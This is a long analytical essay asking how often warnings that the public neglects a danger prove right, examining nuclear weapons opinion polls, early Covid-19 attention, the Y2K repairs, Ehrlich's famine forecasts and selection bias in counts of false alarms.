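Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, stayed up on the night of 6 August 1945 to write about the news from Hiroshima. His essay came out on 18 August. The essay and the short book he made from it reached millions of readers, according to the National WWII Museum's *From Hiroshima to Human Extinction*. In *Modern Man Is Obsolete*, Cousins (1945) argued that humanity had "exalted change in everything but himself" and could survive only under a world government. He wanted the danger "kept in the forefront of public opinion". His opening sentence describes the joy of victory as "severely tempered by fear", so he did not think people were unaware of the danger.

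Albert Einstein went further in a May 1946 telegram appealing for money. In the text reproduced by Det danske Fredsakademi, he wrote that the atom had changed everything except "our modes of thinking", and that the world faced a crisis "as yet unperceived by those possessing power" to make great decisions.

Complaints like these can mean three different things:

- People do not know about the danger.
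- They know about it but do not put it first.
- They consider it very important but do nothing.

A quiz can test whether people know about a danger, and an open-ended question can show whether they put it first. Finding out whether they act on it requires looking at how they use their time, money and votes.

The evidence on what Americans knew about the bomb in 1946 is unusually good because researchers surveyed them in June and August, before and after the navy's atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific. Eberhart (1947) reported the results, mostly from long interviews. She found that 98% had heard of the bomb, including some who had never heard of the United Nations. Only about 1% thought its dangers were exaggerated. Very few believed that other countries could never build one or would need as long as ten years to do so.

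In May 1946, Einstein appealed for $200,000 to teach people a new type of thinking, according to Time's *Crossroads*. By November, his Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists wanted $1,000,000 to inform the public of six facts, Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reported. In a January 1947 letter, the committee called atomic energy the most revolutionary force since the discovery of fire. *Wired* made the same comparison about the digital revolution 46 years later.

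People already accepted some of the six facts. They knew that the bomb was enormously destructive, and most of those with an opinion expected other countries to make it fairly soon. But only a quarter agreed that there was no defence against it, while well over a third thought the United States would find one before anyone else had the bomb. They reasoned that scientists who could invent the weapon could also invent a defence. A third of Americans could not say what the United Nations was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, and most of them thought this would mean handing the secret to foreigners. The scientists were right that the public lacked important information, although nearly everyone already knew that the bomb was dangerous.

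Einstein's claim that "those possessing power" had not noticed the problem was weaker. In March 1946, two months before his telegram, the State Department had published a plan for an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. The American government presented a version to the United Nations in June, but the plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms.

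### Knowing without worrying

In the 1946 interviews, half of the respondents said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Most of those who were not worried accepted that the danger was real, but said that they could do nothing about it, that they were too busy, or that it was someone else's job. Only one in seven gave a reason that amounted to saying there was no threat. "I let the government worry about it," said one respondent. Another said the building trade was so complicated that it left no time to think about the bomb. A fruit picker who was earning a dollar a bushel saw no reason to think about it.

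Eberhart also found that people didn't always use the facts they had learned. Many said peace had become easier to keep because only America had the bomb, and then said other countries would soon have it too. She doubted that repeating the facts would alarm them, but expected that a threatening incident would.

Events over the next two decades proved her right. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), a history of how Americans responded to nuclear weapons, describes cycles of concern and indifference. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and both countries had hydrogen bombs a few years later. An American test in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and made Japanese fishermen ill, and the number of magazine articles on nuclear weapons jumped that year. In 1959, strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, turned up in American wheat and milk.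 The government distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet in the early 1960s.

| Date | What people told pollsters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Control of the atomic bomb is the most important problem for the next year | 2% |
| Summer 1946 | They have heard of the bomb | 98% |
| Summer 1946 | They are worried about it | about 25% |
| Summer 1954 | They worry most about war and other world problems | 8% |
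| 1959 | War, especially nuclear war, is the nation's most urgent problem | 64% |
| 1965 | The same | 16% |

The 1954 figure comes from a survey of 6,500 people directed by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, reported by The Harvard Crimson. Its 8% is not directly comparable with the 64% from 1959, because Stouffer asked what people themselves worried about most, and they naturally thought of money and health, while the 1959 question was about the nation. The fall to 16% needs the same caution, because Boyer cites two collections of polls for the last two figures, and one of them used a question about fears for the country that let people list several. Concern did fall sharply after 1963, but probably by less than the table suggests.

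The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons also dropped steeply after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. In 1976 Cousins complained that "Hardly anyone talks anymore about nuclear stockpiles as the world's No. 1 problem". This complaint was better founded than his first, which he made in 1945 about the most talked-about event in the world. By 1976 public discussion had faded, although the Soviet arsenal had grown several times over since the test ban.

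### Was the silence after 1963 a mistake?

The arms race continued. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty, all of them underground, than in the five years before. It also learned to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. Anyone who judged the danger by the number and power of the weapons would say that people relaxed at the wrong time.

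But the danger also depends on how likely governments are to use the weapons, and that likelihood probably fell. The two countries had come close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, but ten years later they were signing treaties. Boyer accepts that people had some rational basis for being less afraid, but argues that the treaties gave an exaggerated impression of progress. His other explanations fit Hilgartner and Bosk well. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television to show, strategy became a technical subject for a small group of experts, and nuclear power stations gave the atom a friendlier image. The Vietnam War also gave protesters something more urgent to oppose.

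The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered a deeper explanation, which he called "psychic numbing". He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima who had deadened their feelings, and he thought people facing the possible end of history did something similar so that they could carry on as usual. Boyer found this suggestive but objected that it cannot explain why concern rises and falls. If the horror of the bomb makes people numb, they should have been at least as numb in 1961, when they flooded Washington with requests for advice on shelters.

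The same objection applies to Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled Hitler. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine or feel, and that this blinds them to the possibility of apocalypse. He has a point about imagination, since nobody can picture a hundred million deaths. But he published this when nuclear fear was rising, and his claim is hard to test because he can call people blind if they are calm and still say they are not frightened enough if they are afraid.

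### Worrying without acting

Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) accused people of looking away from the danger of nuclear war and returning to their private concerns. It became a bestseller, and that June about a million people demonstrated in New York against nuclear weapons. The public clearly knew about the danger and cared about it, though Schell was right that most people did nothing.

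Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that people's beliefs did not match their feelings or actions. In one survey in Pittsburgh, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from 40% in the 1950s. Together, these answers imply a risk of death comparable to a serious cancer's. Yet people seldom worried about nuclear war. About 77% supported a freeze on both sides' nuclear weapons, but very few wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money.

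Fiske did not find this very puzzling. Most people do nothing political beyond voting, whatever the subject, and there was no evidence that they expected their actions to affect nuclear weapons. People who think a letter would be useless have no reason to write one, however frightened they are. It is also doubtful that people really believed in a one-in-three chance. Someone who has never thought about a probability may pick a number that sounds reasonable when a stranger telephones, and when people in Chicago were asked the same question, the answer was one in two.

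In late 1983 scientists announced that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", and around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Powell notes that nuclear war seemed no more imminent to the public after this publicity, and wonders whether people had reached a saturation point.

Most people now pay nuclear weapons little attention again. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, describes them as an issue the public thinks and knows little about. In an Ipsos survey for the International Committee of the Red Cross, 54% of millennials named corruption as one of the most important issues in the world and 52% named unemployment. CISAC's *Making the threat of nuclear war personal* points out that nuclear war came far down the list. In the same survey, 54% thought a nuclear attack was more likely than not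 within ten years.

### Covid-19 from January to April 2020

Several specialists had publicly warned about Covid-19 by the end of January 2020. On 28 January Luciana Borio and Scott Gottlieb, both former senior American health officials, published "Act Now to Prevent an American Epidemic" in *The Wall Street Journal*. On 31 January Joseph Wu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong estimated in *The Lancet* that about 76,000 people in Wuhan had been infected by 25 January, when China had confirmed only about 2,000 cases. They warned that self-sustaining outbreaks in large cities abroad could become inevitable.

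Newspapers gave readers conflicting advice. At the start of February *The Washington Post* told Americans to "get a grippe", because flu was a much bigger threat "for now". The next day *The New York Times* reported that experts thought the virus looked increasingly like a pandemic. The *Post* was correct at the time, since flu had killed around 10,000 Americans that winter and the coronavirus was not known to have killed any. But it compared totals when the growth rate mattered more. Recorded American deaths from the coronavirus later rose from about 50 on 13 March to more than 25,000 on 14 April, doubling nine times in 32 days.

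Officials disagreed in public too. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that the virus would spread in the United States at some point and might severely disrupt everyday life. The next day President Trump said that the country's 15 cases would soon be "close to zero".

| 2020 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the virus as the top problem | no figure reported | 13% | 45% |
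| Named government or poor leadership | 32% | 27% | 20% |
| Recorded American deaths by the end of the month | 1 | about 4,000 | over 60,000 |

The percentages come from Gallup. UPI (2020) reported that Gallup had not asked about the virus before March, but its question was open-ended, so people could have named the virus earlier, and presumably few did. The president's Senate trial, which lasted until 5 February, helps to explain why government came first. By April the virus had more than twice as many mentions as any other problem. Compared with earlier peaks, Gallup found, the 45% was about level with terrorism a month after the attacks of September 2001, and below only the economy in November 2008, at 58%.

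Share prices and government spending plans changed just as fast. American shares closed at a record high on 19 February, nearly four weeks after China sealed off Wuhan, and by 23 March they had lost a third of their value. On 24 February the White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion to deal with the virus, and on 27 March the president signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, nearly 900 times as much.

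### A neglect that anyone could check

People did neglect the virus in February, although they knew about it from daily news coverage. In a survey between 3 and 16 February, Gallup found that 77% of Americans were confident that the federal government could handle an outbreak. They had left the problem to the authorities, much as people in 1946 left the bomb to the government. This time the authorities had not done enough. The CDC's first test kits were faulty, and for most of February the country could test very few people. Those paying close attention were mainly virologists, some health officials and the companies that had started designing vaccines in January.

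It was brief because the virus soon affected almost everyone directly. Gallup found that by mid-March 24% of Americans were very worried that they or a relative would be exposed to it, and another 39% were somewhat worried. Schools and offices were closing. Nobody had to imagine the danger, as Anders thought people had to do with nuclear war, and no other issue could match its news coverage.

The claim about Covid-19 was also unusually easy to check. In February 2020, an outsider could compare the specialists' warnings with polls, share prices and the government's budget request, and see that few people expected serious trouble. The warnings could also be tested within weeks. By the end of the month Italy had sealed off a group of northern towns, so it was clear that the virus could spread in a rich country far from Wuhan. If a warning made on 1 February had been wrong, that would have been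 clear by April. Cousins's warning about nuclear war could not be tested this way, because he gave no date and a war could always still happen.

Attention fell again before the epidemic was over. In January 2021 the virus killed about 3,000 Americans a day, more than in April 2020, but fewer people named it the top problem than in the spring of 2020. By April 2021, with vaccination well under way, Gallup reported that the share was down to 20%, though the virus was still the most common answer.

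## Would more attention change the outcome? Y2K and the population warnings

The Y2K computer fault received ample attention by the end of 1999. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) did not happen either, at least on anything like the scale he described. Either warning could have been a false alarm, a warning that prompted people to prevent the harm, or some of each. The outcomes are consistent with all of these explanations, so judging what the attention achieved requires other evidence.

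### A fault in two digits

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s usually stored the year as two digits, because memory was expensive and a punched card held only 80 characters. Few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. Bowen (2015) gives the example of a program that works out the age of someone born in 1970:

in 1995: 95 − 70 = 25

in 2000: 00 − 70 = −70

A program that calculated an age of −70 might stop, or it might continue with the wrong age. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes some early cases. In the late 1980s a Marks & Spencer stock system reportedly rejected tinned meat because it read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992 a 104-year-old American received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds, because her record gave her year of birth as 88.

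The correction was simple. Programmers could widen every date to four digits, or they could tell a program to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which was cheaper but only postponed the problem. The hard part was finding all the dates. A large bank might have 50,000 programs that passed dates to one another, and many companies no longer had an up-to-date copy of their own code. Martyn Thomas, who led this work internationally for the consultants Deloitte & Touche, asked 60 IT directors from a single group of companies whether they could rebuild their main systems without introducing errors, and none was confident that they could.

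### Managers who would not listen

Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, noticed the Y2K fault in the late 1970s while running a banking system for IBM. He told Columbia Engineering that his boss replied, "Relax, somebody will fix it by then." An article he published in March 1993 got little attention, according to IT World Canada. That September, *Computerworld* published another of his articles under the headline "Doomsday 2000", which he had not chosen. In the opening, reproduced by RVS, he compared the coming failure to a car crash and said the dates mattered less than "our reluctance to address the problem".

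The claim that organisations were reluctant to deal with the Y2K problem was right. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), Ross Anderson recalls working in 1986 for a British bank that was about to install new accounting software. His boss warned that it used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999, beginning with 180-day deposits. The directors had already approved the purchase and refused to change it. The boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a great deal of money correcting the fault. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15% of senior managers were, and 8% of the organisations had done a full audit.

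More attention in 1986 would have helped that bank a lot, because it could still have chosen different software. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, thinks most organisations could have corrected their dates during ordinary upgrades if they had started early enough. Accountants finally got the attention of company boards. By 1997 most audit firms in Britain had told their clients that they could not approve the accounts without proof that essential systems would keep working.

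De Jager's (1997) warning in *You've got to be Kidding!* was conditional. It described a world without air traffic, traffic lights or deliveries, but began with the words "Unless they are fixed". By 1999 he was telling reporters that the main problems had been dealt with and that flying would be safe, and he spent New Year's Eve on a flight from Chicago to London to prove it.

Others expected disaster despite the repairs. Route Fifty's *2000 could cause recession, experts say* (1998) reported that Edward Yardeni, chief economist of the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, had told a conference that year that it was "time to prepare for trouble". He later put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70%, but the world economy grew by more than 4% in 2000. Forrester Research predicted serious failures in essential systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives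 of IT. Gary North, an American Christian writer with a popular website about the bug, expected society to collapse. LA Weekly fairly pointed out at the time that his religious views did not make him wrong, but society did not collapse.

### What failed in January 2000

Thomas lists dozens of failures after midnight. Fifteen nuclear reactors shut down in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. Ticket machines jammed on some Australian buses. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film that was apparently 100 years overdue. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a mistake in its own repair. Umpleby reports that 80% of the known failures were insignificant, 16% interrupted a service briefly and 4% interrupted one significantly.

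Britain's most harmful Y2K failure took months to come to light. A computer system used by nine hospitals had calculated pregnant women's ages correctly for ten years, then began getting them wrong in January 2000. As a result, more than 150 women received the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. A health visitor in Yorkshire eventually noticed that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition.

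Estimates of the worldwide cost of preparing for Y2K range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas admits they rest on poor evidence. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put American spending at about $100 billion and judged it necessary. The committee had spent two years urging people to act, so it was unlikely to conclude otherwise.

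### The case that most of the money was wasted

Some people, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, had said in advance that the repairs were excessive. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), Quiggin argued that most organisations should have repaired the few systems that had to run without a break and fixed the rest if they failed. He pointed to countries and small firms that had few problems despite preparing little.

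Italy is his best example. Its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In November a British organisation advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year, but the country had hardly any trouble.

However, Italians had done more than their government knew. When the national coordinator rang the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Umpleby attributes this to multinational companies, which had been working with the utilities for some time to protect their own Italian operations. The research firm International Data Corporation estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 for each telephone line, roughly half the $195 spent in the United States. Comparing the two countries suggests that the extra American spending achieved little, but it cannot show what would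 have happened in a country that did nothing.

Late starters also benefited from other people's work. Only six to eight companies made the control systems that worried engineers most, those used in power networks, pipelines and chemical plants, so a correction by one manufacturer could help customers everywhere. In 1996 experts estimated that repairing business software would cost $1 to $2 a line, but automated tools later cut that to a few cents.

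Quiggin replies that if a country could rely on repairs made elsewhere, Australia should have done the same instead of spending 12 billion Australian dollars. This is a good argument against Australian policy, but it doesn't show that the repairs were unnecessary, because somebody had to make them first.

Small firms are a similar case. The United States had more than 23 million of them, and although many had done nothing to prepare, few reported trouble. Most owners who waited made the right decision, but they relied on utilities that had checked their systems and banks that had rewritten their software. Their experience doesn't show that large organisations could also have waited safely.

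Underreporting weakens both comparisons, but only a little, because officials could hardly have hidden a failure as large as a national blackout. They can keep quiet about smaller ones, such as payroll errors. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described some there.

The best evidence for the sceptics came from Cambridge University, and Anderson published it three weeks before 1 January 2000. The university had over 150 departments, colleges and institutes, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators and housed thousands of students. In 1998 Anderson had told them there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. Staff then listed their systems, tested them or asked the suppliers about them, and considered what each fault would do.

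Most systems were fine, and many of the rest only needed someone to enter a new date after the holiday. The university had to replace some alarms, door-entry systems and laboratory counters, but staff could have managed without them for a while, for instance by fitting an ordinary lock. Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously disrupted the university even if everyone had ignored them until January. He had bought a country house with a well in 1996 partly because he feared chaos, but by December 1999 the well was broken and he wasn't sure he would bother to repair it.

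Anderson's method is more informative than counting failures afterwards, because he examined what would have happened without repairs. Its main limit is that suppliers had already provided fixes for the most expensive equipment, such as scanners. Another limit is that a university, unlike a power company, can send its students home for a term if the power fails. Anderson still thought a large bank might collapse.

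### Faults that engineers found first

Engineers could see what an unrepaired system would do by setting its clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried this in 1998, the reactor's computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried it at a plant in Michigan, and the security system would let nobody in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

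These tests are direct evidence that the faults were real, but weaker evidence of how bad the consequences would have been. The Swedish reactor shut down, which is the safe response to a computer fault, and people can force open a factory door. Faults were rare at the food company Kraft, which tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About 4% of those, or three controllers, would have gone wrong in 2000. But each fault would have forced Kraft to stop a production line, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked.

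On 31 December 1996, a control program at an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days so far that year from 366 and got zero, but it could handle only positive numbers. The whole control system shut down and equipment was ruined. This was a leap-year mistake, unrelated to two-digit years, but it shows that waiting for a failure before fixing it could be expensive. The hospital tests show another weakness of that policy, since people can only correct failures they notice.

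### Repair was needed, but collapse was unlikely

Banks, insurers, card companies and government payment offices had real faults in essential systems. For Visa, about 10% of card terminals could not accept cards that expired after 1999. The warning was largely self-defeating for organisations like these, because they acted on it and removed faults that would otherwise have caused errors within days.

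The fear of general collapse depended mostly on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. By the end of 1999, further testing had cut the estimate to 0.001%. A British government report counted roughly 7 billion embedded systems in 1996, so the old estimate meant at least 140 million failures and the new one about 70,000. Quiggin's *Y2K* notes that most faulty chips could not be corrected without scrapping the device, so repairs cannot explain the difference. The original estimate was far too high, and this part of the warning was a false alarm.

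Quiggin also thinks people could have seen this during 1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, and the consultants Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur before January 2000. That implied about twice as many afterwards, yet no critical system had failed by the autumn. His argument was a good reason to stop spending in late 1999, but it doesn't show that the earlier repairs were wasted, because engineers had already repaired some of the systems that got through 1999 without trouble.

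Nobody knows how much of the total was wasted, because no government properly evaluated the spending. There was certainly some waste. Suppliers refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, and one Cambridge department asked for a new microwave oven. Quiggin argues convincingly that managers had good reason to overspend. They could always say the money had prevented a disaster, whereas a manager who argued for doing less would be blamed for any failure, especially in countries where customers were quick to sue.

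### Ehrlich's dates

Ehrlich, who taught at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* by writing that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions changed the period to the 1970s and 1980s. He described three possible futures, and the one he called the most cheerful included perhaps half a billion deaths from starvation.

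Ehrlich's claim was much bolder than de Jager's. De Jager said that computers would fail unless people repaired them, whereas Ehrlich said that it was already too late to prevent the famines he predicted. Even if action did prevent them, he was wrong that it was too late.

| What Ehrlich expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s | Probably 3 to 5 million, and fewer in the 1980s |
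| A substantial rise in the world death rate | A fall from about 13 deaths per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to about 10 in the early 1980s |
| India unable to feed 200 million more people by 1980 | India had nearly 170 million more people by 1980, and their food supply was no worse |

The famines that did occur were terrible, particularly in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, but war and government policy contributed heavily to them. The century's worst famine killed tens of millions of people in China between 1959 and 1961, mainly because of Mao's policies, and ended seven years before the book came out.

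Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended the forecast in *The Population Explosion* (1990) by saying that hunger and related diseases had killed at least 200 million people since 1968. Chronic hunger does kill far more people than famine, but it had done so for centuries and was becoming less common, so those deaths were not the sudden increase Paul had predicted.

### Why the famines did not come

The Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America, was already under way when the book appeared in May 1968. William Gaud, an American aid official, had coined the name two months earlier. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder, had been developing short, sturdy wheat in Mexico since the 1940s. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

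Ehrlich's book therefore came too late to have caused the change that did most to prevent famine, but earlier warnings may have contributed to it. Two American foundations set up an international rice institute in the Philippines in 1960 because they feared that Asia's population would outgrow its food. In 1966, with India short of grain after a drought, President Johnson released American food aid a little at a time to press the Indian government to invest in farming. So the general warning about food and population probably helped, to some extent, to prevent the famine it predicted.

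Birth rates fell too, from about five children per woman worldwide in the late 1960s to about 2.3 today. Ehrlich's admirers say he helped, because his book sold over two million copies, he appeared on television often, and he made family planning a respectable cause. Congress had begun to set aside money for family planning abroad before the book came out, but he may well have helped to sustain that funding.

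Brazil's government ran no national programme to lower births and for years wanted a larger population. Yet births fell from about six per woman in 1960 to fewer than three by the early 1990s. Education, city life and cheap contraception can evidently lower birth rates without an official campaign. But more attention can speed up the decline moderately and without force, as it did in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. Health workers there began offering contraceptives to women at home in about half of the villages in 1977. Fertility fell in all the villages, but it ended up about 15% lower in those that received the visits.

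### Harm done by acting on the warning

Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". He also supported a proposal to stop sending food to countries that seemed beyond saving, including India. If the American government had stopped food aid during a bad harvest, it might have caused one of the famines he predicted.

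India's government coerced people into sterilisation after Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975. Officials set quotas and withheld ration cards, licences or wages from people who did not comply. The worst of the campaign came just after a record grain harvest. Doctors carried out about 8.3 million sterilisations in the year to March 1977, three times as many as in the year before. A later inquiry recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

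India had run a population programme since 1952, and Indira Gandhi's government chose its own methods, so Ehrlich did not cause the sterilisation campaign. But the belief that disaster was close made foreign officials more tolerant of those methods. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited India in 1976 and praised its determination. Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) describes how foreign agencies had supplied money and encouragement for years. Voters removed Gandhi from office in 1977, and sterilisations fell below one million a year. The campaign also damaged the reputation of voluntary family planning.

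China's one-child policy, introduced in 1979 and 1980, went further and lasted 35 years. Fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three, partly because of heavy official pressure. Doctors sterilised about 20 million people in 1983 alone. Song Jian, a missile scientist who helped design the policy, had taken ideas from European models of population and resources, so Western alarm had some influence in China too.

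Overspending on Y2K wasted money, but some of the new computer equipment was useful anyway. People sterilised by force could seldom have the operation reversed. A government that acts on an uncertain warning therefore has good reason to choose measures it can stop or undo. Ehrlich's supporters could have got most of the benefit they sought from voluntary contraception and better seeds, which would have been worth having even if he was wrong.

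### The bet with Julian Simon

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that metals would not become scarcer. Ehrlich's side chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the inflation-adjusted price of those quantities had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, they would pay him. The price fell, although the world's population had grown by more than 800 million, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

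The bet was on metal prices, which are little guide to famine, although commentators often treat it as the final verdict on *The Population Bomb*. The result also depended on the decade, because metal prices were high in 1980 and fell with the recession that followed. Katherine Kiel and colleagues calculated in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won about six in ten of the possible ten-year bets since 1900. The 1970s figures on food supply and death rates are much better evidence against him.

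### Surviving the predictions

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues more broadly that people since the First World War have expected technology to destroy civilisation, through new weapons, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and now artificial intelligence. He writes that experts show a catastrophe is possible in principle, then they or their popularisers slide into saying it is close. After twenty or thirty years, he says, the public loses interest and moves on to another feared catastrophe.

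This describes Ehrlich well. Population could in principle outgrow the food supply, but he had little basis for dating the famines to the 1970s. Landau-Taylor also accepts that each prediction should be judged on its merits.

The long run of survival is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of five dangers had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 3%. The record therefore counts heavily against anyone who thought all of these disasters likely, but hardly at all against anyone who thought each worth a precaution. The record is also skewed towards survival, because a destroyed civilisation could not have added its own case.

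A society's survival also doesn't show whether its precautions were needed. People deliberately solved several of the problems Landau-Taylor uses as examples. He says that the normal operation of industry dealt with pollution, but adds that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory. Factories seldom paid for filters until a law required them, and the laws followed years of public alarm. Anyone who cites clean rivers as evidence that the alarm was unnecessary has to explain why the rivers would have become clean without it.

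### Evidence that would separate the two

The ozone warning is a well-supported example of a self-defeating warning. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone by releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987. Chlorine levels high in the atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and then declined, and the ozone layer has begun to recover, as the chemistry predicted.

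Assessing the Y2K risk required a different kind of evidence, which a government could have collected cheaply in 1998. It could have chosen 1,000 computer systems at random, made unrepaired copies, set the clocks forward, and recorded what broke and how long recovery took. If none had failed seriously, the true rate of serious failure would probably have been below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no serious failures in 1,000 tests is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. That result would have reassured small firms, but it would not have been enough for a power grid, where one failure in 1,000 could matter greatly and engineers had to test the actual equipment.

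Almost all of the population growth Ehrlich feared took place, but the famines he forecast did not follow. The world's population was about 3.55 billion in 1968 and growing by about 2% a year. At that rate it would have reached 4.5 billion by 1980, and it actually reached about 4.4 billion.

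## What counts of past warnings and forecasts show

Atomic energy, cold fusion, Y2K and *The Population Bomb* are all famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often neglect claims come true. Someone weighing a new claim would ideally start from a *base rate*, the share of such claims that turn out true. Several researchers have systematically counted past warnings or forecasts, but their results range from zero to well over half, largely because they counted different things.

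### Why famous cases give no base rate

Suppose people make 100 neglect claims, of which 10 are true. Decades later, people remember 80% of the true ones but only 10% of the false ones, because historians look for anyone who foresaw a great change.

| | Claims made | Claims remembered |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 8 |
| False | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 17 |
| Share true | 10% | 47% |

Anyone who counts the remembered claims will think that nearly half of all such claims come true, when the real figure is one in ten. This is *selection bias*, the distortion that arises when the cases we remember or study are not typical of all the cases there were. Its size depends on how much better people remember the true claims:

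odds among remembered claims = odds among all claims × (share of true claims remembered ÷ share of false claims remembered)

In the example, 10:90 × (80% ÷ 10%) gives 80:90, or eight true claims for every nine false ones. Working backwards from the famous cases to the base rate requires both rates of remembering, which nobody knows. If people remembered 20% of the false claims instead of 10%, 31% of the famous cases would be true instead of 47%.

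A critic who collects foolish panics will tend to overstate how often warnings are wrong. Suppose there were 100 claims, of which 10 were true. If the critic finds 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, the collection will contain 72 false claims and one true one, so warnings will look wrong about 99% of the time. If the critic deliberately leaves out every true claim, warnings will look wrong 100% of the time, however many were true.

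### Lists of failed panics

The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* is a collection of this last kind. It includes only scares its compilers considered unfounded, so it can't show how often scares are unfounded.

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tried to be more systematic in *The Global Warming Alarm*. They searched the literature and asked experts for past alarms like the one about climate change, and collected 71 suggestions. They kept 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of catastrophe caused by human activity, and people had called for strong action. They judged none of the 26 forecasts accurate. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but thought the execution "disturbingly flawed".

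It is suspicious that none of the 26 alarms was counted as accurate. The ozone warning of 1974 arguably meets all three criteria, and the chemistry behind it was right. It must have been either left out or marked wrong because governments prevented most of the damage. Experts asked to think of an "alarm" may also think of false ones first.

Some of the panics that people cite never happened. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world". Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and railway by-laws put "insane persons" in a separate carriage. New Yorkers demanded that lighting companies bury their overhead wires after a series of fatal accidents, including a telegraph lineman's death in 1889. But it is hard to find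 anyone credible who expected either invention to destroy the world.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and in 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it. Physicists had already studied the possibility and rejected it. The popular idea that every major invention caused apocalyptic fear seems to be wrong, although these are only a few technologies and a forgotten sermon might contain an exception. Landau-Taylor's list of feared catastrophes is more accurate, because it begins only after the First World War.

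### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a much more careful check of the critics' lists, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* by Hansen and Tickner. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a few works, including the list of unfounded health scares.

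They accepted a case as genuine only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. To decide, they consulted international scientific reviews first, then national ones, then journal articles.

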